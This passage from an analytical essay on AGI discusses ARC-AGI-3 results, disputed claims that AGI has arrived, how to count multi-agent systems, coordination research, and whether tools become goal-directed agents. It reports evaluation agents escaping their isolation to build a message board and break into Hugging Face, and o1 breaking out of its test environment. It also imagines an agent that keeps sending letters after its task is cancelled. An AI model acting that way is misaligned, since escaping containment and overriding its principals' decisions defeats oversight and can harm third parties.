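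Human testers remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a harness that preserves a model's reasoning makes the conditions more alike, and using the adapter shouldn't count as cheating. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, but a person who forgot their thoughts after every move might not manage either. The standard harness is more useful for comparing companies, because all their models run under the same conditions and the results don't depend on hidden reasoning that only the company can inspect.

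The foundation did relax its rules, since it had said in March that official scores would not use any harness. But its original worry was about help designed for particular games. In one early experiment, a harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The adapter, by contrast, contains no advice about the games and worked on nearly all of them. The foundation had also predicted that the most general ideas from harness research would end up in companies' own products.

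Of the November models on ARC Prize's *Results* page, GPT-6.2 scored highest at 100%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter to get its perfect score.

### Why a full score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules, definite goals and no random events, while the real world is complicated and open-ended. An exhibition can go wrong because a lender changes her mind, and nothing like that happens in the games. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that the test measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency rather than all of human intelligence.

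The foundation's annual contest, whose entrants build systems specifically for the ARC tasks, provides more direct evidence that a high score doesn't require general ability. Faisal reports that in December 2026 the winner scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24% the year before, and another team won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. All the winning programs can run offline. Nobody suggests that they can also do unrelated work, such as drafting an insurance contract. Astra's score means more than theirs because Astra is good at many other things, but those other abilities are a large part of the evidence that it is general.

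The scoring also leaves out some kinds of efficiency. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the adapter, Astra needed about 52% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average, but a model can reason for any length of time between actions without losing points. Astra's best run cost \$18,817 for 55 private games, or about \$340 each, while human testers received roughly \$13 per game before bonuses. Computing prices may fall, though, and it would be strange for a definition of intelligence to depend on current ones.

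The result is still important. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, its designers expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after AI could finish the games. They now say they were wrong about frontier models, which tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

### The claims of September 2026

Brockman introduced Astra to reporters on 3 September. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that he said AGI's arrival might turn out to be "about this model" and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He emphasised Astra's ability to operate a computer, and wrote the same day that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes his "I think we're there" alongside one of OpenAI's own definitions of AGI, systems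 that are generally smarter than humans. But Brockman also left readers to decide whether Astra qualified.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. This doesn't strictly contradict announcing the AGI era, since someone can think a term is badly defined and still think it applies. But his description makes it hard to hold OpenAI to anything it says about AGI, because the announcement would then be marketing.

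Four days after the briefing, Huang wrote that AGI had arrived with Astra. His company, Nvidia, is a major partner of OpenAI, so he had a commercial interest in the announcement, though that doesn't make it false.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that "generally smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with which tools. She doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That reasoning supports only the weaker conclusion that we can't tell whether Astra is AGI.

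On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs the field's main research conference, compared Astra with tests researchers had proposed over several decades. The Lovelace Test, for example, requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from how they built the machine. The Nilsson Employment Test checks whether machines could do the jobs people are paid to do. The society concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and that nobody had tried Astra on many of the proposals. Even for the Turing and Lovelace tests, the evidence came from earlier GPT models.

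Astra would fail older tests that need a body, such as the coffee test, however well it reasoned. Recent definitions often leave out physical tasks, so some standards have become easier for machines to meet. People who complain about the AI effect rarely mention these changes.

### Ten tasks set in advance

The AGI Society's comparison also includes ten tasks from a bet that Marcus made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They agreed that an AI able to do eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, and set a deadline of the end of 2027.

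Many people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning the basics of an unfamiliar video game within a few hours. Others, such as writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs or translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, need an expert. Three require an AI to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help.

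A system that did the other seven perfectly would still need to succeed at one of those three to reach eight. Very few people could do any of the three, and probably nobody who has ever lived could do eight of the ten. Passing would therefore be convincing evidence, but it isn't a reasonable minimum for human-level intelligence, because an AI that failed might still be as general as any person.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written on the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) said that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He was impressed by Astra, and felt vindicated that it wrote compact symbolic descriptions of the ARC games, because he had argued for years that AI needs such models of the world. But he expected plenty of problems with open-ended tasks. His count of zero already looks too low, or soon will, because Astra formalised and verified the Navier–Stokes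 proof that month. This is a good example of the proof-translation task, though the bet requires a system to handle arbitrary proofs.

### Telling fair revision from evasion

A standard is most credible when its author wrote it down before seeing the result. The Marcus–Brundage tasks are the best example here, with a list, a pass mark and a deadline. ARC Prize is also a fairly good example. It began previewing ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, when ARC-AGI-2 was still far from beaten, and says it made clear at launch that a full score wouldn't prove AGI. But it invited some confusion by also saying in March that its leaderboard was meant to show how close models are to human-level general intelligence.

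Brockman and Huang do much worse. Since 2018, OpenAI's charter has defined AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Brockman could have shown that Astra meets this definition, but he offered benchmark scores and a personal judgement instead. Believers who named their standard years earlier are in a better position. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Critics may think that standard is too low, but Agüera y Arcas has not lowered it to fit Astra.

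A standard can be dropped if it proves to be a bad one, even if it was written down in advance. Hofstadter published his guess about chess well before Deep Blue, but it was still right to abandon chess as a test once Deep Blue had shown how to win without general intelligence. The replacement should measure the same ability as the original test was meant to. Marcus's more careful Turing test would do this, but Stanford's statistical comparison did not, even though it was also called a Turing test.

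ARC-AGI is a harder case. Chollet's aim has stayed the same since 2019, and it plausibly covers learning by exploration as well as learning from examples. But ARC-AGI-3 seems to test something that ARC-AGI-2 did not. In November, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap may come from the harness or the severe scoring. Anyone who had treated ARC-AGI-2 as a test for AGI could still fairly complain that the new version added a requirement.

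The next version may be more questionable, because ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself. The first three versions used tasks that were easy for ordinary people, so failure revealed a gap between machines and people. Most people can't improve an AI system or make an original discovery, so failing such a test would show only that a machine falls short of exceptional humans.

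Individual sceptics can make the same change without noticing. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The second point may be a fair criticism, but the first is not an objection to a claim of *human-level* intelligence. Agüera y Arcas thinks many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, and Goertzel's first point fits this pattern, although he helped to popularise the term.

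It is also reasonable to ask critics what result they would accept. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived once it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The foundation can therefore call the gap "definitionally a moving target" without being evasive. It keeps looking for such tasks, and if it can't find any, AGI has arrived by Chollet's criterion.

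Walsh's standard is similar. He said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This commits him to a prediction, but the search needs a limit. People have trivial failures too, which magicians exploit, and a determined examiner will find some in any mind. A fairer version would fix the number of attempts in advance and count how often Astra failed.

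Believers should also be asked what results would prove them wrong. Marcus will lose his bet if an AI does eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, but Brockman did not name any failure by Astra that would have changed his mind.

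## What makes many parts one agent, and what unity adds

It isn't always obvious what system produced a test result. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the proof as 11 days' work by its model Claude. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026), published in November, attributes the same proof to dozens of agents and a researcher who directed them. The two accounts are compatible because every agent was a running copy of one Claude model. Whether one system wrote the proof or dozens did depends on whether we count models or running copies.

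### Ways to count agents

Someone who calls a system a single agent might mean at least six different things:

- **Weights:** all the parts use the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
- **Memory:** each part can use what the others have found out.
- **Reasoning loop:** one running model does everything in sequence. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define a single agent in this way, as having a "solitary reasoning locus". It can use tools and criticise its own work, but if a second running model joins in, the system is a team.
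- **Controller:** one part assigns the work and can overrule the rest.
- **Goal:** all the parts work towards the same outcome.
- **Responsibility:** one person or organisation answers for the results.

A mixture-of-experts network shows why we can't simply count parts. Some layers of such a network contain many smaller networks, called experts. For each word or piece of a word $x$, a router scores the experts, picks the best few, and adds up their outputs:

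$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight that the router gives it. A layer with 64 experts might use two of them at a time, but one sentence may pass through dozens. These experts are very different from the museum's insurance and transport specialists, because developers train them together with the router on the same task of predicting text, and none of them could answer a question alone.

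The table compares a model of this kind with two other systems. In one, 10,000 copies of a model each help a different customer. The other is a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers, all using the same model, that Anthropic ran in November to write the Fermat proof again.

| Criterion | 10,000 copies with separate customers | Mixture of experts in one conversation | Lead with 999 helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
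| Weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Memory | 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 private memories and one shared database |
| Reasoning loop | 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Controller | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Goal | Up to 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Responsibility | 1 for the model's faults, up to 10,000 for its uses | 1 | 1 |

The mixture of experts is one agent by every criterion, although it has the most intricate internal structure. Each of the other systems can count as one agent or as at least a thousand, depending on the criterion. Anyone deciding whether a system is "unified", as some forecasting questions require, therefore needs to say which criterion they are using.

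### Which criterion matters

Sharing weights is a poor test of being the same agent. Suppose two museums want to borrow the same painting, and each negotiates through a copy of the same model. The copies have opposite aims, and each hides the most its museum will pay. It would be odd to call them one agent, since a single agent can't bluff itself. Models with different weights can also form one agent. The members of the museum's company could come from five developers and still run the exhibition together.

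Sharing a goal is too weak a test of whether many parts form one agent. Two laboratories trying to cure malaria share a goal even if neither has heard of the other. Shared legal responsibility is also too weak a test, because a contract could make one firm liable for three unrelated programs without changing how they work.

The reasoning loop is the easiest criterion to check, because an experimenter can identify it by inspecting the software, and it suits Kim and colleagues' purpose well. But it is a poor guide to what a system can do. If one service plans the exhibition each morning and another carries out the plan, the system has two loops. A programmer could instead have one model do both jobs in turn and get much the same behaviour.

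Memory and control are closest to the reason for requiring integration. In the earlier example of a contract with an arithmetical error, the letter fails if the result of the calculation never reaches the program that writes the letter. This suggests a practical test with two parts. The first is whether one component acts on information that matters to it but was given to another. The second is whether anything resolves the conflict when two components are given conflicting plans. A well-run group agent in List and Pettit's sense would pass, and so would a single competent model. The 10,000 copies with separate customers would fail both parts.

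On this test unity is a matter of degree, and it can change while a system is running. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they discovered a shared store of software packages and used it to build a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, which reinforced false beliefs about how the evaluation was scored, and about 700 of them took part in a coordinated break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A count based on the design would have given 1,200 separate systems, but by the end of July hundreds of them were sharing information and acting together, without having been given a shared memory or a leader.

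### What gets lost in a handoff

A single agent has all its earlier reasoning available when it takes the next step. The members of a team have to compress what they know into messages, and some of it gets lost. Kim and colleagues call this a "coordination tax".

Suppose a project goes through 20 handoffs, and at each one the next agent receives everything it needs 98% of the time. If any failure ruins the project, the chance of success is

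$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

A reviewer who catches and repairs half of the failures would raise the chance of success at each handoff to 99% and the overall chance to about 82%. Cutting the number of handoffs helps even more. If four agents each do five consecutive steps, there are only three handoffs, and the chance that all three succeed is about 94%.

The calculation changes if the work is parallel. Suppose 20 agents each research a different lender and report to a coordinator. With the same 98% reliability, the coordinator gets 19.6 good reports on average. A failure usually leaves the museum without a good report on one of the 20 lenders, whereas in a chain it can spoil every later step.

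A single agent doesn't escape the problem completely. When its record of a long task outgrows its working memory, the harness may replace the older part with a summary, as OpenAI's did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The agent then loses any detail the summary leaves out, just as it would if a colleague had handed over the work and left that detail out of the message. A single agent's advantage is therefore greatest on tasks that fit in its working memory.

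### Single agents and teams compared

Most comparisons of teams with single agents are hard to interpret because the teams also get more computing power or better instructions. Kim and colleagues held the tools, prompts and total computing budget constant. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, although one model was no longer available for two of them. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

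- In an independent team, agents work without communicating, and a program joins their outputs together.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents discuss the problem with one another.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets some members talk directly.

This made 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. The percentages below are relative changes from the single agent's average score, so a rise from 35% to 63% counts as about +81%.

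| Benchmark | Work | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Entry-level financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | +9% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Technical tasks by typed command | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

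Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read a company's filings while another looks for news about a merger. Crafting in Minecraft is mostly sequential. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks in the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although the recipe took only an instant to look up and every agent could already see the inventory.

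That example is partly evidence of bad management. A sensible coordinator would have given the whole job to one agent, and the team would then have done about as well as that agent alone. The PlanCraft results therefore show how much dividing a sequential task lowers performance, not that having colleagues available makes an agent worse.

The single agent's success rate is also a confounding factor. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tend to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Single agents averaged 57% on PlanCraft but only 35% on Finance Agent, so teams had more room to improve on the financial tasks whatever their structure. The 45% threshold isn't strict, since single agents averaged 63% on WorkBench and decentralised teams still did slightly better. The records of what the agents did make the sequential explanation plausible, but the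 two effects are hard to separate with only six benchmarks.

Kim and colleagues' statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, but it chose the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back to test it. Their most quoted number, 17.2, estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the agents' records. Imas and colleagues cite it as showing that uncoordinated teams amplify errors up to 17.2 times, but measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

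Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, got much better results from teams of agents that had no assigned roles and communicated through a shared folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a team of $k$ communicating agents solved as many tasks as $4k$ agents working separately, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. Teams also reliably solved some tasks that no single agent could solve.

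They also tried open-ended engineering problems. In one, agents had to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits. Four communicating agents got it down to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four separate agents reached 3,160 and the human record was 2,461. The communicating agents could use each other's discoveries immediately instead of each having to make them alone.

Kim and colleagues asked whether to spend a fixed budget on one agent or divide it among several, while Park and colleagues mostly asked whether several agents that are already running should communicate. One agent could be best for a small sequential job even if a large group should nearly always share its discoveries. Park and colleagues warn that separate agents may do better when computing power is limited or when nothing clearly measures progress. A museum exhibition has no score that goes up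 as the work improves, so their results on compression may not carry over to it.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, making a clear request and getting a clear result. They have trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear place in a hierarchy. Current agents therefore cooperate best in teams that are already most like a single agent in their control and goals.

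### Proofs by dozens of agents, and by thousands

The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is among the most impressive work that teams of agents have done. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof runs to 129 pages, and mathematicians had been working for years to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents generated roughly 6 billion tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, according to Martin and colleagues.

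The Fermat project nearly failed because its agents lacked unity. Martin and colleagues report that in Claude's early attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. Anthropic solved this by moving them to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements from which it follows. Any agent could break a statement into pieces, and the others could check which pieces were ready to prove. Each proof was in its own file, so the agents didn't interfere with one another. The agents already had the same weights and the same goal, but the project seems to have succeeded only because they also gained a shared memory.

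For the November run, Anthropic replaced Prove2Me with an ordinary database in which 1,000 agents could claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Anthropic told the lead agent to divide the problem and the helpers to expect instructions from the lead. The team finished in 28.7 hours without any researcher steering it. That was about nine times as fast as before, and the team produced a third as much text.

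However, people did some of the directing in advance. They gave the agents 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results that the September team had already proved. Choosing good milestones is a large part of planning a proof. The November model was also newer, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the size or organisation of the team.

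Formal proofs suit teams because they split into thousands of pieces and Lean rejects any piece that is wrong. A faulty proof therefore can't pass from one agent to the next and spoil later steps, as an error could in the chain of 20. Most work lacks these advantages. If one agent makes a promise to a lender and forgets to record it, no such check catches the omission.

OpenAI used a still larger team for its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. According to *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent systems, 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens. One agent working continuously at the same speed would have needed about a century. Brown said that teams mainly get more thinking done without waiting years for the answer, but that they are less efficient than one agent thinking for longer because no single agent in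 a team has all the context.

Imas and colleagues report that Brown attributes less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents. Xu Chao's Chinese account of the interview, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, gives a narrower version, in which Brown was talking about the Navier–Stokes result. According to Xu, Brown said the main reason for success was a very strong general model, and that the use of many agents was eye-catching and might get too much credit, but contributed 10% at most.

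Brown's figure is an informed judgement, not a measurement. It is more credible because he works on multi-agent systems and might be expected to emphasise their importance. But percentages of credit are hard to interpret when both factors are necessary. If a weaker model would have failed with any number of agents, and a single agent running the strong model would have needed decades, OpenAI needed both the strong model and the team of agents to get an answer that week.

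The ARC-AGI-3 results support Brown's broader point that the model matters more. Park and colleagues' largest teams, made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved only about 8% of the public tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the private games without a team, even with the less helpful of the two harnesses. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that adding agents will dramatically increase capability.

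According to the patchwork hypothesis, general ability could emerge from agents that lack it individually. The most striking results so far fit this poorly, because every member of the team was a copy of the same very capable model. Each copy already had most of the range of ability, and working as a team added speed and shared discoveries.

### Coordination as a skill

Imas and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat coordination, the ability to work with others, as a skill that agents have to varying degrees. They separate it from competence, which is skill at particular tasks such as coding or writing. Their paper is about how AI might change companies, but it also gives an unusual definition of AGI. A *minimal AGI* matches or exceeds the average human in both competence and coordination. It does not beat the best human at every task, and its coordination is below a threshold defined in their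 model.

In their illustrative example, a firm with $m$ workers produces the following amount per worker:

$$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{1.75\,m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{c-1}$$

$L$ is the firm's competence, and $c$ is the average coordination skill of its members. The middle term represents the gains from dividing up the work, which are large at first and then level off. The last term represents the cost of keeping everyone informed, less whatever workers gain by building on each other's output. If $c$ is below 1, this cost eventually wins, and output per worker is highest when the firm has

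$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-c} - 1$$

members. At $c = 0.75$, the best size is six. At $c = 0.95$ it is 34. Above 1 there is no best size, because each new member makes the others more productive however large the firm is. Imas and colleagues call an AI above this threshold "supercooperative". Greater competence raises output at every size but doesn't change which size is best, so a brilliant model with average human coordination would still work best in teams of about seven.

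They calculate competence as the harmonic mean of the firm's average skills, which gives extra weight to weak skills. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills, so its competence is 5. An AI model that scores 3 at both has a competence of 3, so it beats each of these people individually but loses to a mixed team of them. Adding copies of the model doesn't help. The copies can divide up a job, but they all have the same weaknesses, so a team of them still averages 3 at both skills.

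The example also has coordinators, who score 1 at coding, 1 at writing and 0.97 at coordination. Any test of individual competence would rank them last. Yet adding a coordinator to a team of six raises the team's total output from about 83 to 91. That gain is more than three times what the coordinator could produce alone. Tests of single models could likewise miss a machine's ability to coordinate, which illustrates Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' complaint that AI researchers mostly measure systems in isolation.

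There are good reasons to expect AI to become better than people at coordinating. Genewein and colleagues pointed out that AI systems can share complete memories. Copies of one model can also have a single objective, whereas human colleagues have limited attention and worry about their own careers. But Imas and colleagues think current models still coordinate badly. They cite research suggesting that adding agents brings only about half the benefit of letting one agent reason for longer. They also report that OpenAI researchers observed that agents trained together easily settle into working separately instead of dividing the job.

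Imas and colleagues admit that their formula is somewhat ad hoc, and they don't present its results as forecasts. A bigger problem is that the formula gives each agent one number for coordination, which couldn't describe what Kim and colleagues found. In their experiments, centralised teams of the same models did 81% better than single agents at financial analysis and 50% worse at crafting. Coordination therefore seems to depend on how well a team suits its task as well as on its members' skill.

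It may also depend on what surrounds the models. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, argues that a language model is a vast store of patterns and that AGI needs a separate layer to control it. This layer would keep the model on the intended task, check whether its reasoning supports its answers, keep track of the model's commitments, and decide when a group of agents should settle on a conclusion or refuse to give one. In Chang's view, training models to reason for longer only makes them better at imitating this control.

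The Fermat project offers some support for both accounts. The agents failed until they had a suitable shared record, which is one thing Chang's layer would provide. Two months later, a newer model managed with a plain database and organised much of the work itself. If the improvement came from the model, the agents could now do some of the coordination that engineers once had to build around them. Anthropic could test this by giving the September model the same database, milestones and lemmas.

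## Whether broad capability brings goals with it

Engineers can build coordination into the software around a model or leave the model to learn it, and the same may be true of planning. If every broadly capable system eventually becomes a planning agent, it hardly matters whether a definition of AGI requires planning agency. If some never do, the requirement excludes them, including anything like the museum's answerer.

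### Why people turn tools into agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 that an AGI could run in "tool mode". Like an agent, a tool works out which action would best achieve some aim, but it displays the answer instead of acting on it. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky expected AGI to work like this by default, because nearly all software already separates working out the best action from carrying it out.

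Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools of this kind will lose out to agents, for two reasons. The first is economic. People want tasks done rather than advice on how to do them, and a person who has to approve each step slows the work. If human approval takes up a share $h$ of the total time, no improvement in the AI can speed up the whole process more than $1/h$ times. A trading firm whose human supervisor causes half of the delay can at most double its speed by improving its AI.

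As an AI system gets faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a system takes nine hours to prepare a batch of loan agreements and the curator takes one hour to approve them. If the system becomes 100 times faster, its part takes about five minutes, and the curator's hour makes up 92% of the total.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games from about 2007, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

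This argument is strongest where speed is decisive or where a person can no longer judge the AI's work. It is weaker for an exhibition, because an hour of approvals makes little difference when lenders take weeks to reply. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may delay the change, but thinks the pressure will always be there.

The second reason is that systems learn faster if they can choose what to do. Suppose a conservator knows only that a glue softens somewhere between 0 and 100°C, and wants to find the temperature to within a tenth of a degree. Testing temperatures at random would take on the order of a thousand attempts, while testing the middle of the remaining range each time would take only ten. Similarly, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, reached professional strength by predicting human moves but became superhuman by playing against itself. Chai and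 Railton (2025) argue in *Agency in Humans and AI* that every action is also an experiment, because its result can differ from what the agent expected, and that agency is therefore a core part of how AI can become more intelligent.

The argument from learning is more convincing about how developers should train a system than about what the system will do afterwards. A program that learned by playing millions of games against itself can still be limited to recommending moves. Gwern also uses "action" very broadly, to include choosing which part of an input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing. The answerer could do both without ever sending a letter. Language models acquired much of their breadth by predicting a fixed body of text, though developers now also use trial and error to train them to reason.

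Even so, the difference between a tool and an agent may be small. Gwern points out that GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, could already imitate agents well. *Tools want to become agents* adds that if someone asks a tool for the best plan, the plan should use the most effective resources available, including the tool itself. The tool might well advise that person to give it an email account so that it can help carry out the plan.

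### The money pump

Another argument for goals doesn't depend on what customers want. It begins with the cost of inconsistent preferences. Suppose an art-buying agent prefers a still life to a seascape, a portrait to the still life, and the seascape to the portrait, each time strongly enough to pay \$1 for a swap. It owns the seascape. A dealer offers these trades:

1. The agent pays \$1 to exchange the seascape for the still life.
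2. It pays \$1 to exchange the still life for the portrait.
3. It pays \$1 to exchange the portrait for the seascape.

The agent now has the painting it started with and \$3 less. The dealer can repeat the trades until the agent runs out of money, which is why philosophers call this a money pump. A very capable agent would presumably notice the problem and fix it, so many people have concluded that advanced AI will have consistent preferences, and therefore goals.

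The theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, mentioned earlier in connection with Drexler's services, specifies what consistency requires. The agent must be able to compare any two options, and its preferences must not form a cycle. If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. Finally, adding the same chance of some third outcome to both options must not reverse its preference between them. If an agent meets all four conditions, there is a utility function $u$ such that it prefers one gamble to another exactly when

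$$\sum_i p_i\, u(x_i) > \sum_i q_i\, u(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the chances of outcome $x_i$ under the two gambles. For example, an agent might give the seascape a utility of 1, the still life 0.6 and the portrait 0. It would then prefer the still life to a coin toss between the other two, because 0.6 is more than 0.5.

The theorem doesn't prove that an agent must meet the conditions, and avoiding a sure loss may not require all of them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *why not subagents* argues that an agent can avoid strategies that leave it worse off without acting like a maximiser of expected utility. Suppose an agent can't rank a Turner against a Goya, but prefers the Turner in its original frame to the same painting without it. It might exchange the framed Turner for the Goya, and then the Goya for the unframed Turner. Each exchange seems acceptable, but together they leave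 the agent worse off. The agent can avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than something it has already given up, even though it still can't compare the Turner with the Goya.

### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a more basic objection. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises it, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed.

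It is easy to construct such a function. Let $\pi(h)$ be what the system does after a history $h$, and define the utility of an action $a$ as

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Whatever a system does, some utility function over whole histories gives that behaviour the maximum score. A broken lift whose doors open and close all day maximises a function that ranks that exact sequence of door movements highest. The art-buying agent's trades can also count as consistent if its preferences concern whole histories and not just the painting it ends up with, because it may have wanted to spend \$3 on three trades.

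Shah's objection is correct, so we can predict almost nothing from consistency alone. The argument from consistency to goals needs another premise, that the system cares about outcomes such as which painting it has at the end. The *Comment* accepts Shah's reasoning but argues that it misses an important connection between consistency and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. Grace describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

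Training is the most plausible source of the missing premise. If developers reward an art-buying system for the collection it has at the end of the year, systems that trade in circles will score badly, and training will tend to eliminate the habit. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed behaviour from systems trained on results, but it comes from the training rather than the theorem, and it applies less to a system trained to give good answers.

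A reasonable way to distinguish the long-running agent from the lift is also to treat a utility function as informative only if it predicts choices other than those used to construct it. "Open the exhibition by October within the budget" is a short description that predicts what the agent will do in situations nobody has seen yet, such as a lender's sudden refusal. The lift's utility function only lists its movements, so nobody could write it without observing them first.

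### Assigned tasks and lasting goals

A system can pursue a goal that someone else chose. Chai and Railton observe that people set most of the goals of present AI systems, which are free to choose only plans and sub-goals. For example, a passenger names the destination, and a driverless car decides when to change lanes.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, thinks AI does not qualify as generally intelligent because general intelligence includes defining and adjusting one's own goals. An algorithm's aims always come from the people who supply its instructions, data and objectives, whereas a living thing continually builds and repairs itself, so it has an aim that nobody gave it, which is to stay alive.

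By this standard, the long-running agent could never be an AGI, however well it ran the museum. But an employee who accepts a project from a manager is no less intelligent for it. Jaeger could reply that the employee is able to choose other goals. That is true, but the requirement then becomes an ability that we could test in machines too, and it would no longer matter where a particular goal came from. His claim that algorithms can deal only with well-defined problems now seems too strong, since GPT-6 Astra can work out the aim of an unfamiliar game without instructions, though the game's designers still chose that aim.

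A more useful question is what a system does when its task ends. Suppose the curator cancels the exhibition in July. A system with only an assigned task stops writing to lenders, while one with a lasting goal of its own might try to save the exhibition, first by arguing and then by sending the letters anyway. Before the cancellation, both are planning agents and may write identical letters.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an article on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, claims that AIs tend to become "more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix some faulty tests. o1 showed initiative, but it was carrying out a task it had been given, so the example is evidence of goal-directed behaviour and much weaker evidence of a lasting goal. A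 system can still do serious harm without a lasting goal. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an assigned evaluation.

### Do preferences become more consistent with scale?

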